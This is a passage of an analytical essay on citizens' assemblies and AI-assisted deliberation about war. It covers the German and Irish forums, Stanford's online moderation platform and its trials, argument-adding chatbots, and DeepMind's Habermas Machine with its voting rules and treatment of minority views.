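The organisers commissioned two research institutes to evaluate the assembly. According to Renn's summary in *Evaluation Bürgerrat*, members were diverse but not representative, treated one another fairly, and had too little time for active deliberation. About 88 per cent of those surveyed were satisfied with the results. RIFS's *Top Marks for Citizens’ Assembly on Germany’s Role in the World* reports that the evaluators judged the assembly a successful prototype overall. The Bundestag's staff thought the subject was too broad and too dependent on prior knowledge. Members debated more freely on topics that touched their own lives, such as sustainability.

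Members handed over their recommendations in March 2021, and politicians from across parliament promised to study them but had no duty to do more. In a legal opinion on citizens' assemblies, Ziekow (2021) argued that under the constitution such recommendations may only inform the Bundestag and must not bind it, even in practice. Three days after the invasion of Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a 100-billion-euro fund for the armed forces and promised to exceed the 2 per cent target. This matched the assembly's note on spending, but the war explains the decision far better than the assembly does.

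The Bundestag adopted the format of the citizens' assembly more readily than its advice. Bundestag (2022), by the parliament's research service, records that the coalition that took office in late 2021 promised that the Bundestag would set up its own assemblies on concrete questions and consider their results. The first, in 2023, was about nutrition. In the summer of 2025 the Bundestag's president, Julia Klöckner, dissolved the unit that organised them, according to Bürgerrat's *‘A terrible signal’* (2025). The Humanistische Union, a civil-rights group that opposed the closure, reports that the governing parties could not agree on another assembly.

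### Ireland's forum and the triple lock

Ireland belongs to no military alliance, and a rule called the triple lock limits when it can send troops abroad. *Dáil votes to abolish the Triple Lock by 79 votes to 71* (Burne, 2026) explains that deploying more than 12 personnel requires a government decision, approval by the Dáil (the lower house of parliament) and a UN mandate. Opponents object that Russia, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council, can veto an Irish mission. Supporters value the rule because it keeps Irish soldiers out of operations that the UN has not approved.

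In June 2023 Micheál Martin, then deputy prime minister and minister for foreign affairs and defence, convened a Consultative Forum on International Security Policy. Invited speakers held public panel discussions in Cork, Galway and Dublin over four days, and a written consultation received over 800 submissions, according to Diplomat.ie. Ireland was well known for its citizens' assemblies, one of which had helped lead to the 2018 referendum on abortion. Critics asked why there was not one on neutrality.

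The quarrel over speakers began before the forum opened. Michael D. Higgins, the president, told a newspaper that Ireland was drifting away from its traditional foreign policy, an unusually open criticism of government policy for an Irish president. He also complained about the military figures on the panels and mocked the British honour held by the chair, the political scientist Louise Richardson. He later apologised for the remark about Richardson, but by then the speaker list was national news.

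The order of topics could also influence opinion. In its response to the forum, the peace group StoP (2023) lists four first-day sessions, on the global security environment, European security after the invasion of Ukraine, cyber-attacks and threats at sea. Peacekeeping and the triple lock came on the second day. Martin had told parliament that the aim was to examine whether current policy "remains fit for purpose" in a changed Europe (Oireachtas, 2023). All these subjects were reasonable to include, but opening with a day on new dangers makes it easier to conclude that the policy is out of date. A supporter of neutrality might have started with what it had achieved and what Ireland would lose by weakening it.

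Richardson's report appeared that October. It described a "prevailing view" that the government should reconsider the triple lock, but called that view "contested" and found no popular mandate to abandon neutrality, according to The Irish Times' *‘No public appetite’ to change Irish model of neutrality* (2023). The speakers were invited and the people who wrote in chose to, so neither group's views could show what most Irish people thought.

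The report also mixed summary with Richardson's own analysis. Sherlock's *Security forum chair says neutrality ‘not necessary’ for Ireland’s reputation* reports her finding that Ireland could be respected for doing good abroad without being neutral, and that neutrality alone would not earn it that respect. A hurried reader could mistake her judgement for something the participants had agreed. Any summariser, human or machine, can avoid this by separating what people said from its own conclusions.

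Tonra (2023), in *Contestation and Confusion*, found few areas of consensus and noted that the report made no specific policy recommendations. Martin, in *Triple lock gave authoritarian Putin a de facto veto*, found a "striking degree of consensus" on many aspects of Ireland's international engagement. Both can be right, because people can agree about aid and peacekeeping while disagreeing about who should authorise a mission. But Martin's article argued against the triple lock, so readers could easily infer that the public agreed about the triple lock too.

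The government then drew up a bill to remove the UN requirement. In October 2026, three years after the forum, the bill passed its second stage in the Dáil by 79 votes to 71 (Quilty, 2026, *Irish Government wins Dáil vote to scrap Triple Lock*). Opposition parties were angry that the government had cut the debate short, according to The Irish Times' *Triple lock Bill passes Dáil vote amid Opposition anger over curtailed debate* (2026). Some members of Fianna Fáil, Martin's own party, also wanted changes. By 3 December, 12 of them were ready to support the bill after an amendment from their colleague Willie O'Dea, according to McNally's *12 Fianna Fáil TDs to back triple lock bill* (2026).

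### Who picks the people, the speakers and the question

The minister who convened Ireland's forum later argued for changing the rule it discussed. Even a fair discussion in Cork would have looked suspicious to people who thought he had already made up his mind. An AI moderator could not have resolved Higgins's complaint by dividing speaking time evenly among the panellists, because the complaint was about who sat on the panels.

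The German organisers gave potential opponents a say earlier. All the parties in parliament could comment on the choice of experts, and the organisers added more experts in response. The speakers in the group on the European Union included Ulrich Vosgerau, a lawyer who had represented the far-right party AfD in court. At the handover ceremony, the AfD's Bernd Baumann said his party had been sceptical of the organisers but would look at the results in detail. Such a polite remark is weak evidence of trust, but the Irish government got less than that from its opponents.

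These cases do not show that drawing members by lot made the difference. The German assembly attracted little media interest, and no bill depended on it, so people had little reason to attack it. The Irish forum dealt with a rule that the government might change. Opponents of the bill might also have rejected a citizens' assembly that reached the same conclusion. A better test would be to hold an assembly, with speakers approved by both sides, on a defence bill that parliament was about to vote on.

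### Why people outside the room should defer

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that the rest of the public would have no good reason to defer even to an assembly that did everything right. Supporters of assemblies say that members resemble the population and that deliberation improves their opinions, but Lafont points out that the second claim undermines the first. After members have studied and argued for weeks, their opinions no longer match those of people who have not, as the large shifts in the American polls illustrate.

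An outsider who disagrees with the result therefore cannot tell whether attending would have changed their mind or left them in the minority. On Russia, for example, they might have joined the 117 or the 25. Lafont calls it blind deference to accept the majority's view without being persuaded by its reasons. Voters also defer to members of parliament, but they choose those members and can remove them at the next election, while nobody outside an assembly has that power over its members.

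Most members of the German assembly faced a similar problem. They voted on the security proposals without having studied the subject, so they had to rely heavily on the 30 members who had. Unlike the public, they could question those members before voting.

Deliberative democrats have several replies. Fishkin argues that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think under good conditions, and that this deserves weight even though most people never experience those conditions. Lafont can answer that what people would have accepted is different from what they do accept. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, defends assemblies because a lottery, unlike an election, gives everyone an equal chance of a seat. That makes the selection fair, but it gives people outside the assembly no reason to think its conclusions are right.

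Mark Warren and John Gastil (2015) make a more modest and more convincing case. Nobody can study every issue, so people already rely on parties, newspapers and friends. A group of ordinary citizens with no career at stake may be a better guide than most of these, provided it explains its reasons and others remain free to disagree. In Oregon, panels of about twenty voters have written short statements on ballot proposals, which the state has printed in the official voters' guide. Ireland's assembly on abortion was similar in that the whole electorate voted afterwards. Lafont also accepts assemblies that start a public debate or challenge a government's policy. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether an assembly's recommendation should count before the wider public has considered it.

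War strengthens Lafont's objection mainly because of secrecy. Outsiders can normally read the evidence and judge an assembly's reasons for themselves, but if its members had seen secret intelligence, outsiders would have to take those reasons on trust. They might also have no chance to object before the fighting starts. Deferring to an assembly also has far worse consequences for some people than for others. A conscript who is told that 60 per cent of an assembly favoured a deployment may fairly reply that its members will not be the ones fighting.

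On the other hand, citizens already defer to their governments about war, often based on intelligence they cannot see. A citizens' panel that questioned ministers in public could reduce that deference, even if it had no decision-making power. Lafont's objection is therefore strongest against using an assembly to authorise a war, and much weaker against using one to demand better reasons for it. It is also weaker for long-term choices such as the triple lock, where there is time to publish the evidence and let the wider public debate it before parliament votes.

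## Stanford's automated discussion moderator

One reply to Lafont is to let far more people deliberate, so that fewer have to defer to those who did. In Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020), Alice Siu of Fishkin's centre describes a dream of hundreds of thousands of groups deliberating at once, but says it would be too hard to train thousands of people to moderate them. Her centre and a group of Stanford engineers therefore built the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which runs video discussions without a human moderator. More than 30,000 people had taken part by the end of 2025, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), by three of the platform's developers, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong. Most of them discussed subjects such as climate change, social media or AI.

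### How the software runs a group

A group ideally has 8 to 15 members, who join through a web browser with their microphones off. To talk, a member clicks "Request to Speak" and joins a queue that everyone can see. When their turn comes, their microphone turns on and a 45-second timer starts. When it runs out, they can rejoin at the back of the queue. Anyone can interrupt for up to 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's timer. The developers also tried a weighted queue that divided speaking time slightly more equally, but early testers preferred the plain one because they could see how it worked.

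If a member has been silent for about three minutes, the software usually shows them a private message, such as "We would like to hear what you think." If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone gets one. Some messages ask about an argument the group has hardly discussed.

The organiser supplies the agenda, typically three to six proposals, and the arguments for and against each one appear beside the video. Any member can call a private vote on moving to the next proposal. The group moves on if more than half of those who respond agree, provided that at least two do. Otherwise the software moves the group on after 120 per cent of the allotted time, or after 100 per cent for the last proposal. Many sessions end with the group drafting and ranking questions for a panel of experts.

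This leaves little time to talk. In a one-hour session, the questions for the experts take 15 minutes and the recorded instructions about five, so each of four proposals gets ten minutes, enough for thirteen full turns. In a group of ten, most members would speak once about a proposal to send troops abroad.

To catch abuse, the software transcribes what people say, checks it against a list of words and gives it a toxicity score. When it flags a speaker, or a member reports one as abusive or off-topic, the software polls the rest of the group and passes the result to a human supervisor, who can mute or remove the speaker. In 2020 the group's vote was enough to silence a speaker for a few minutes, according to Stanford HAI. Leaving the decision to a supervisor is safer in a discussion of war, where a majority might be offended by someone explaining the enemy's point of view.

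### Which parts use AI

The queue, timers and votes follow fixed rules that don't depend on what people say. AI transcribes the speech, estimates each contribution's toxicity and relevance, and tracks which arguments the group has covered. Since April 2025 it can also merge the groups' questions into a shorter list for the experts, sometimes rewording them. Gelauff and colleagues describe no other point in a session where AI writes text that participants will hear. They also suggest that generative AI could draft agendas for human experts to check.

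The platform's biggest American test took place in 2021, before the developers added the messages about neglected arguments in May 2022. It mainly tested a queue, a clock and a voting procedure, so it is poor evidence that a language model can moderate a discussion.

### The national test on climate and energy

In September 2021 Stanford and Helena, the non-profit behind the 2019 Dallas poll, held a national deliberative poll on climate and energy entirely on the platform. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, selected 962 Americans to deliberate in 104 groups and a separate sample of 661 as the control group. Both samples answered the questionnaire in August and late September, and another in October 2022, shortly before the congressional elections.

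Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of the 72 policy questions, when chance alone would produce about four such changes. But with nearly a thousand people, even a tiny change can be statistically significant. If individual changes on a scale from 0 to 10 had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an average shift of about 0.16 points (1.96 × 2.5/√962) would be significant. The shifts among Republicans were much larger. On many proposals, their support rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more.

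Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people at earlier events had rated human moderators. These ratings are good evidence that participants found it pleasant to use, but weaker evidence that it was neutral, since participants in the Pennsylvania poll also gave high ratings to a briefing that contained an error.

To measure polarisation, the researchers picked 27 questions on which at least 15 per cent of each party had started at opposite ends of the scale. On 22 of them, participants' answers changed significantly compared with the control group's, and overall the two parties moved closer together. Most of the movement came from Republicans, and those most sceptical of climate policy moved furthest. The researchers count any narrowing of the gap between the parties' averages as depolarisation, even if only one side moves, though a Republican whose views hadn't changed might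 see that as conversion.

A year after the event, participants had not shifted strongly towards either party overall. But those who thought climate was important were more likely than similar people in the control group to want a Democratic Congress, by 10 per cent among those who rated it most important. Those who thought it unimportant were 23 per cent less likely to want one. There was no such pattern for crime or the state of democracy, which nobody had discussed at the event. Deliberation may therefore have led people to connect their vote with their view of the issue. This evidence is less certain than the immediate changes of opinion, because the event could have changed who rated climate as important, so the people being compared may have differed in other ways. The researchers also relied on which party people said they wanted to control Congress, and didn't see how they voted.

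### When nearly every opinion moves the same way

Almost all the changes were towards doing more about climate change. A neutral process can produce such a lopsided result, because a fair discussion should move people towards one side if the evidence favours it. Participants also came to agree more with four factual statements about climate change, especially those who began most sceptical. They didn't accept everything they heard. Democrats warmed to new nuclear power stations, while most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas.

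But a briefing or panel that leaned towards climate action could have produced much the same pattern. Comparison with the control group cannot rule this out, because its members saw neither the briefing nor the panel.

The software is a less likely cause, since a timer cuts off both sides after 45 seconds. The display could still favour one side, because the organiser chooses the order of the arguments and which ones appear without an extra click. The developers did not add an option to shuffle the arguments until May 2025, and the shuffle was not fully random until January 2026.

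A critic can check participants' factual beliefs about climate against a large body of published science, but has no comparable way to check a belief about whether China would back down if America promised to defend Taiwan. If an automated discussion moved nearly everyone towards supporting that promise, it would be much harder to tell whether they had learned something or been given a slanted briefing.

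### Automated and human moderators compared

*Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode*, by Herne and Grönlund, describes a better test of the software itself, which Finnish researchers ran in November 2023. They recruited 671 participants through a random sample of 30,000 Finns and randomly assigned them to meet face to face with human moderators, on Zoom with human moderators, or on the Stanford platform. Groups of about ten all discussed the same four citizens' initiatives, two on drug policy and two on fuel prices and taxes. All participants received briefing materials and could question experts.

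Participants in all three conditions learned, and their opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarised. The amount of change differed slightly, but Herne and Grönlund conclude that the type of meeting did not affect the outcome overall. The comparison between Zoom and the Stanford platform is the most useful because both groups met online and differed mainly in whether a person or the automated moderator ran the discussion.

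The study could still have missed a modest effect. If the three conditions were about equal in size, each had about 224 people, and the margin of error for the difference between two conditions would be up to 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/224), or about 9 percentage points. Questioning the same people before and after narrows that margin, but a bias of a few points could easily go unnoticed. On a closely divided question, such as whether to bring back conscription, a few points could decide which side has the majority.

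The researchers had also predicted that participants would on average become "more progressive", according to *Good deliberation regardless of mode*, an earlier account of the study by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues. Past deliberative polls may justify that prediction, and making it in advance is good scientific practice. But a conservative might reasonably ask why the organisers expected a balanced discussion to favour the other side. Organisers of a poll on defence would face the same question if they expected participants to become keener on alliances. Fishkin and Siu are among the authors, so Stanford took part in testing its own platform, though most of the team worked at Finnish universities.

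Two other comparisons are consistent with this. Gelauff and colleagues report that an audio-only trial on farm policy in Nepal found mostly similar results online and in person. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) found that a Japanese poll on the platform performed about as well as an earlier one with human moderators on a similar topic. It also found early signs that men and women took part more equally online. The Japanese polls were separate events, so their participants may also have differed.

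The software randomly skips some of its messages to silent members, which provides good experimental evidence of their effect. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared 27,899 messages with 5,222 skipped ones. Within 30 seconds, 10.4 per cent of members who got a message asked to speak, compared with 6.4 per cent of those whose message the software had skipped. The first message to a person worked best, and the benefit was gone by the fourth. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, later rated the contributions that followed a message no worse than those that followed a skipped one.

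From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault stopped these messages from appearing, but the logs recorded them as shown. Twelve deliberations with at least 100 participants, including the Nepalese trial, took place between April and December 2025. Anyone evaluating an automated moderator should therefore check what participants saw as well as the logs.

### Chatbots that add missing arguments

A more active moderator could tell the group what it has overlooked. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested such a chatbot in two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people in Britain. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes in a text chat about whether health care should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with a list of arguments the researchers had compiled from a survey of 66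 experts. It picked a missing argument at random and posted it with the words "Have you considered".

The chatbot appeared under the name Alex, and the researchers varied whether they labelled it as a participant or a moderator. In the second experiment some groups also saw that it was an AI.

| Label on the chatbot | Distinct arguments per group, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
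| No chatbot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| AI participant | not tested | 16.4 |
| AI moderator | not tested | 16.6 |

These counts exclude the chatbot's own messages. But it introduced up to three arguments per discussion, and groups with it mentioned only one or two more arguments than groups without it, so participants may have just repeated what it told them. That would be a modest success for a deliberation, as long as the list of arguments was fair.

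Labeling the chatbot as AI made no significant difference. When it was presented as a participant, the chatbot significantly increased the number of arguments each person mentioned in the first experiment but not in the second. Passing off a chatbot as an ordinary participant would be manipulation, and these results suggest there is nothing to gain by it.

In the second experiment, however, participants in most of the groups with a chatbot thought the discussion represented people's views less well than participants without a chatbot did, and felt they had a less equal chance to contribute. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's messages interrupted the conversation, and that a list of mainstream arguments may have left people with unusual views feeling ignored. They also warn that people may be less open to new arguments on a more divisive subject than AI in health care.

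In discussions about war, most of the chatbot's influence would come from its list of points to raise. A list drawn from foreign-policy experts in January 2003 might well have left out the possibility that Iraq had no banned weapons, and the chatbot would then never have raised it.

### Whether people accept an AI facilitator

People seem to mind an AI more when it intervenes in an argument. In a survey experiment for *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a project with Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker, participants read heated conversations written by a language model, each followed by a facilitator's message. They rated the facilitator as less warm and less competent when it was labeled "AI" than when it was labeled "human", even though the wording was identical. Participants who had already been exposed to the AI facilitator were much less averse to it.

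Participants preferred messages that acknowledged feelings or helped each side see the other's perspective. They least liked messages that told people what others do or what the community expects. All of them were judging someone else's argument, and a second study, with live conversations, is still under way. The chatbot in the British experiments only supplied arguments, which may be why its AI label mattered so little. A moderator in a discussion of war would probably also have to deal with anger, and the label could then reduce people's trust in it somewhat.

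### What carries over to war

The platform came closest to the subject of war in a Canadian deliberative poll in March and April 2021, which included security as one of four subjects. *La politique étrangère selon le peuple canadien* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) covers 444 participants and a control group of 300. After deliberation, participants' support fell from 81 to 73 per cent for Canada leading a global effort to end the use of chemical weapons, from 89 to 83 per cent for a well-funded, transparent security budget, and from 71 to 69 per cent for an alliance of democracies against the challenges from China and Russia. The control group showed no significant change.

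In the American test, by contrast, support for government action on climate had grown when people used the same software, so it doesn't seem to push people towards more ambitious policies on every subject. The Canadian poll is evidence that people can discuss security policy on the platform, but participants weren't deciding whether to send soldiers into a war, which is much harder to discuss.

Fishkin explains in *Foreign Policy by Canadians* that local branches of the Canadian International Council, a foreign-policy association, tested the draft briefing by using the platform to discuss what it had left out. The council also co-sponsored the poll, and its members may share certain assumptions about the world. For a poll on war, organisers could ask veterans' groups and peace campaigners to discuss what the briefing leaves out.

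Equal speaking time is the easiest part of neutrality to check, because the platform records when each turn starts and ends. The platform doesn't guarantee equal time, though, because members have to ask to speak. Among the Canadian participants, 89 per cent agreed that the platform let everyone take part, but only 67 per cent thought members of their group had participated relatively equally. Equal time for each person is also different from equal time for each side. If seven members of a group support an air strike and three oppose it, equal turns give the opponents 30 per cent of the time. That may be fair to the individuals, but when the public rallies around the government, some groups might hardly hear the case against a war.

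Grief and fear are harder for the software to handle. Someone whose son is at the front may stay silent for three minutes because they are too upset to speak, and a message saying the group would like to hear from them could hurt them. Ashish Goel, one of the platform's creators, told Stanford HAI that a human moderator can read body language and sense undercurrents in the room, which a chatbot cannot do well. A veteran's account of a friend's death could overrun the 45-second turn, and the word list or toxicity score might flag it as abuse. Organisers can lengthen the turns or switch off the queue, but it is hard to tell from the trials on drug policy, fuel taxes and climate what would work in a discussion about war.

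Secret information is a problem for both human and automated moderators. Stanford tells its human moderators not to correct false statements or add outside information, and the software follows the same rule. Replacing the human therefore doesn't make the problem much worse, and participants still depend on the experts to correct mistakes. The software can't detect when the experts are wrong about the intelligence or can't discuss it.

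The platform also gives administrators powers that would matter more in a discussion of war. They can watch a group without its members seeing them, mute a speaker, and overrule a vote on whether to move on. The platform keeps recordings and transcripts too. A serving soldier might speak less freely under these conditions, especially if the defence ministry had commissioned the event, or might accidentally reveal a secret that is then recorded in the transcript. An independent organiser could hold these powers instead of the ministry, tell participants who can watch them, and publish a record of every intervention.

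## Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is the best-known AI mediator. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it to draft statements that people with opposing opinions can all endorse. Stanford's software runs a discussion and collects participants' conclusions through a questionnaire, whereas an AI mediator writes the conclusions itself. DeepMind named the machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The published tests cover British domestic questions such as the voting age and the minimum wage, so any conclusion about war drawn from them is an inference.

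### How the machine turns opinions into a statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question. A group usually has five members, who never talk to one another. Each spends five minutes privately writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words, knowing that an algorithm will write the group's statement.

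1. One language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
2. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the 16 drafts.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
4. The machine repeats these steps to produce several winning drafts. The members rank them, and the same voting rule picks one.
5. Each member privately criticises that statement. The machine then drafts and selects revised versions, which the members rank again.
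6. Each member says whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

The first three steps amount to a simulated election, with 16 statements as candidates and a model casting everyone's vote. DeepMind trained the voting model on rankings by earlier participants. It gives each draft a score r for each person, and the gap between two scores determines how likely that person is to prefer one draft to the other:

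P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If draft A scores 2 and draft B scores 1, the model predicts that the person will choose draft A 73 per cent of the time. The drafting model learned from statements that earlier groups had rated highly. Both models therefore learned what people endorse, which is not always accurate or precise.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. A statement that beats all the others wins. If no statement does, because the results form a cycle, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories linking the statements. DeepMind chose it because nearly identical drafts do not split the vote with this method.

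### Five people decide whether to arm an ally

Suppose five people consider what to send an ally under attack, and the machine offers them three statements.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | No weapons | Air defence only | Long-range missiles |
| Two | Long-range missiles | Air defence only | No weapons |
| One | Air defence only | No weapons | Long-range missiles |

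"Air defence only" beats "no weapons" by 3 to 2 with the votes of the two members who want missiles, and beats "long-range missiles" by 3 to 2 with the votes of the two who want no weapons. It therefore wins, although only one person ranked it first.

Whether this group's statement supports arming the ally at all depends on the voting rule. A runoff would eliminate "air defence only" first, because it has the fewest first choices, and "no weapons" would then beat "long-range missiles" by 3 to 2.

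There is a good formal case that the compromise is fair. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose a test called the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin devised in 1981. It lets a minority block a statement if its members all prefer enough of the alternatives. With n voters and m statements, a coalition of T voters blocks a statement if they all prefer the same S statements to it and

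S/m > 1 − T/n

The two members who want missiles can block "no weapons", because they prefer both alternatives to it and 2/3 is greater than 1 − 2/5. The other three members can block "long-range missiles" in the same way. "Air defence only" is the only statement that passes, because each member prefers at most one statement to it, and blocking it would take four members who preferred the same one.

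But a ranking records the order of people's preferences, not their strength. The two who want no weapons might be content with air defence because it protects blocks of flats, and the two who want missiles might see it as a useful start. Or the first two might think that sending any weapon means joining the war, while the other two think that sending only air defence would lead to the ally's slow defeat. Each person's ranking would be the same in both cases. In the second case, a report that the group "supports air defence only" would hide that four of the five think the policy is wrong, for opposite reasons.

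Organisers can tell these cases apart by asking how strongly each member endorses the winning statement. The Habermas Machine already collects these ratings on a seven-point scale, so they could publish the ratings beside the statement.

The result also depends on which statements the machine drafts. If it had never drafted "air defence only", "no weapons" would have won 3 to 2, and checking the vote count alone would not have revealed the omission.

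### The 2024 experiments

DeepMind's researchers tested the machine with 5,734 people in Britain in 2023 and published the results in *Science* in October 2024. All the authors were affiliated with the company whose product they were testing, but they registered their main analyses in advance and published the data.

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement that the group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The margin was modest and the mediators were amateurs, so a professional might have beaten the machine. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the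 researchers controlled for length.

A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. But they saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Those two qualities would matter most in a statement about war.

The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the share of members on the smaller side of a question from the share on the larger side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to about one person switching in every five groups. In the first of these experiments,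 the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side of neutral, even if some held their view strongly and others only slightly, rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions but received no joint statement, and their groups did not become less divided. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when groups had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's. The effect may therefore come from working on a joint statement, whether a person or the machine writes it.

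The researchers also recruited 200 people who matched the British population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions on topics that included immigration, Brexit and climate change but not war. The sessions had no experts or briefing phase. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42 to 57 per cent, but opinion on Brexit did not change.

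On asylum, a minority view became the majority view without participants hearing any expert evidence. Every group used the machine, so there was no control group. The researchers checked whether groups moved towards whichever side the machine's statements favoured and found no significant link. But the estimate was positive (0.11, with a standard error of 0.07), so a modest influence remains possible. A similar shift in a deliberation about sending troops could reverse the result.

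### What happens to minority views

An AI mediator designed to win everyone's endorsement could end up pleasing only the majority. To test for this, Tessler and colleagues used software that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". They then estimated how much the minority's opinions had pulled the statement towards their side. In groups that began divided, the minority made up 29 per cent of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 0.36, so the minority's influence on the revised statements exceeded its share of the group.

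The criticism seems to have improved the statements for the group as a whole. In the main experiments, members preferred the revised version 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have liked it only because it came last, so the researchers ran a further test in which all 245 people wrote criticisms but the machine did not always use them. Members ranked the statements higher when the machine had used their criticisms.

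A weight of 0.36 measures how far a statement leans towards the minority's position, not whether it includes their reasons. For example, "we should help our ally, but carefully" leans slightly towards the opponents without mentioning any of their reasons. The measure is also rough, since an opinion's place on the line explained only about 41 per cent of the variation in how people rated their own positions.

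Ordinary summaries by language models do worse at representing minority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on Americans' written opinions about ten subjects. For two of the subjects, tariffs and the effects of AI on people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked the writers whether most Americans would disagree with them. They scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary captured each opinion. When writers said most Americans would disagree, their opinions scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI.

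These gaps are small, but larger than chance would explain. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. When they used software to identify unusual opinions, regardless of how the writers saw their own views, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. The main weakness is that another AI model did the scoring, and its scores correlated only moderately with human judgments (about 0.48). The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be fairer.

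The two results are compatible. The Habermas Machine worked with about five opinions at a time, and anyone it had misrepresented could complain before the final version. A single objector among a thousand is much easier to overlook, and a one-step summary gives them no chance to reply. A defence ministry that summarises thousands of submissions usually works this way. The round of criticism is therefore probably worth keeping in any system for deliberation about war, even if organisers replace everything else.

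Models can also lean towards powerful interests when they write comments themselves. *DOCKET* (2026) compares public comments on American federal regulations with comments that language models wrote on the same proposals. The models mostly repeated points made by government bodies and businesses, and rarely those made by unions, campaigners or individuals, even when the researchers told them to adopt a persona. The Habermas Machine has less opportunity to do this because it starts from what its participants wrote. The danger would be greater if an organiser asked a model to add "missing" perspectives on a weapons programme.

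### Weak points in the simulated election

Some of the machine's creators examined it more cautiously in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which considers each stage of the simulated election. The drafting model had no special mechanism for producing a varied set of candidate statements. The voting model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves. The researchers suggest showing members how the model expects them to vote, so that they can correct it. This would be particularly useful on war, where someone might support an ally's cause but oppose sending weapons.

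The system also assumes that people are sincere. Suppose the two members who want no weapons pretend to prefer missiles to air defence. Missiles then beat air defence by 4 to 1, air defence still beats "no weapons" by 3 to 2, and "no weapons" still beats missiles by 3 to 2. Under the Schulze method, the result is a tie between "no weapons" and "long-range missiles". The two members would have eliminated air defence, the compromise, but would risk getting missiles, the outcome they like least. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes were real. Participants in the experiments had little to gain by lying, because no policy depended on the result.

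Chooi and colleagues object to the voting rule because a slight majority can override a minority completely. They imagine a machine that drafts 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method chooses the insult. In wartime, the target might be residents born in the enemy's country. Under the veto test, even a small minority could block such a statement, because it would prefer 99 per cent of the alternatives.

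How often this would happen is less clear. Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on simulated Americans, using 100 voters and 100 statements at a time. For each winning statement, they calculated roughly what share of voters one would have to ignore before no coalition could block it, with zero as the ideal. On abortion, the Schulze method averaged 0.011, slightly worse than a veto-based rule at 0.001, while counting only first choices averaged 0.087.

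The same study found a bigger problem with the drafting. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, a language model that combined their statements on abortion scored 0.23, where lower is better, while a statement picked at random scored 0.18. Describing the voters to the model lowered its score to 0.11. These drafts came from simple instructions and did not go through the Habermas Machine's election, and a language model played all the voters. Still, a garrison town or a pacifist congregation may have opinions on war that are far from the middle ground a model would draft, and organisers should test the machine on such groups first.

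Another test suggests that drafting more candidates may not help. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) rebuilt the procedure with a small open model and scored the statements on fairness to the participants they served worst. The score was about 15.5 with either one candidate or fifty, and a simpler selection method did better throughout. But the test used no human ratings, and the rebuilt version lacked DeepMind's special training. That training mattered in 2024, when DeepMind's small voting model outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model.

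### Vague wording and false consensus

A false consensus is a statement that makes its supporters seem to agree when they do not. Vague wording is the easiest way to produce one. All five people in the example might endorse "we should help our ally defend itself".

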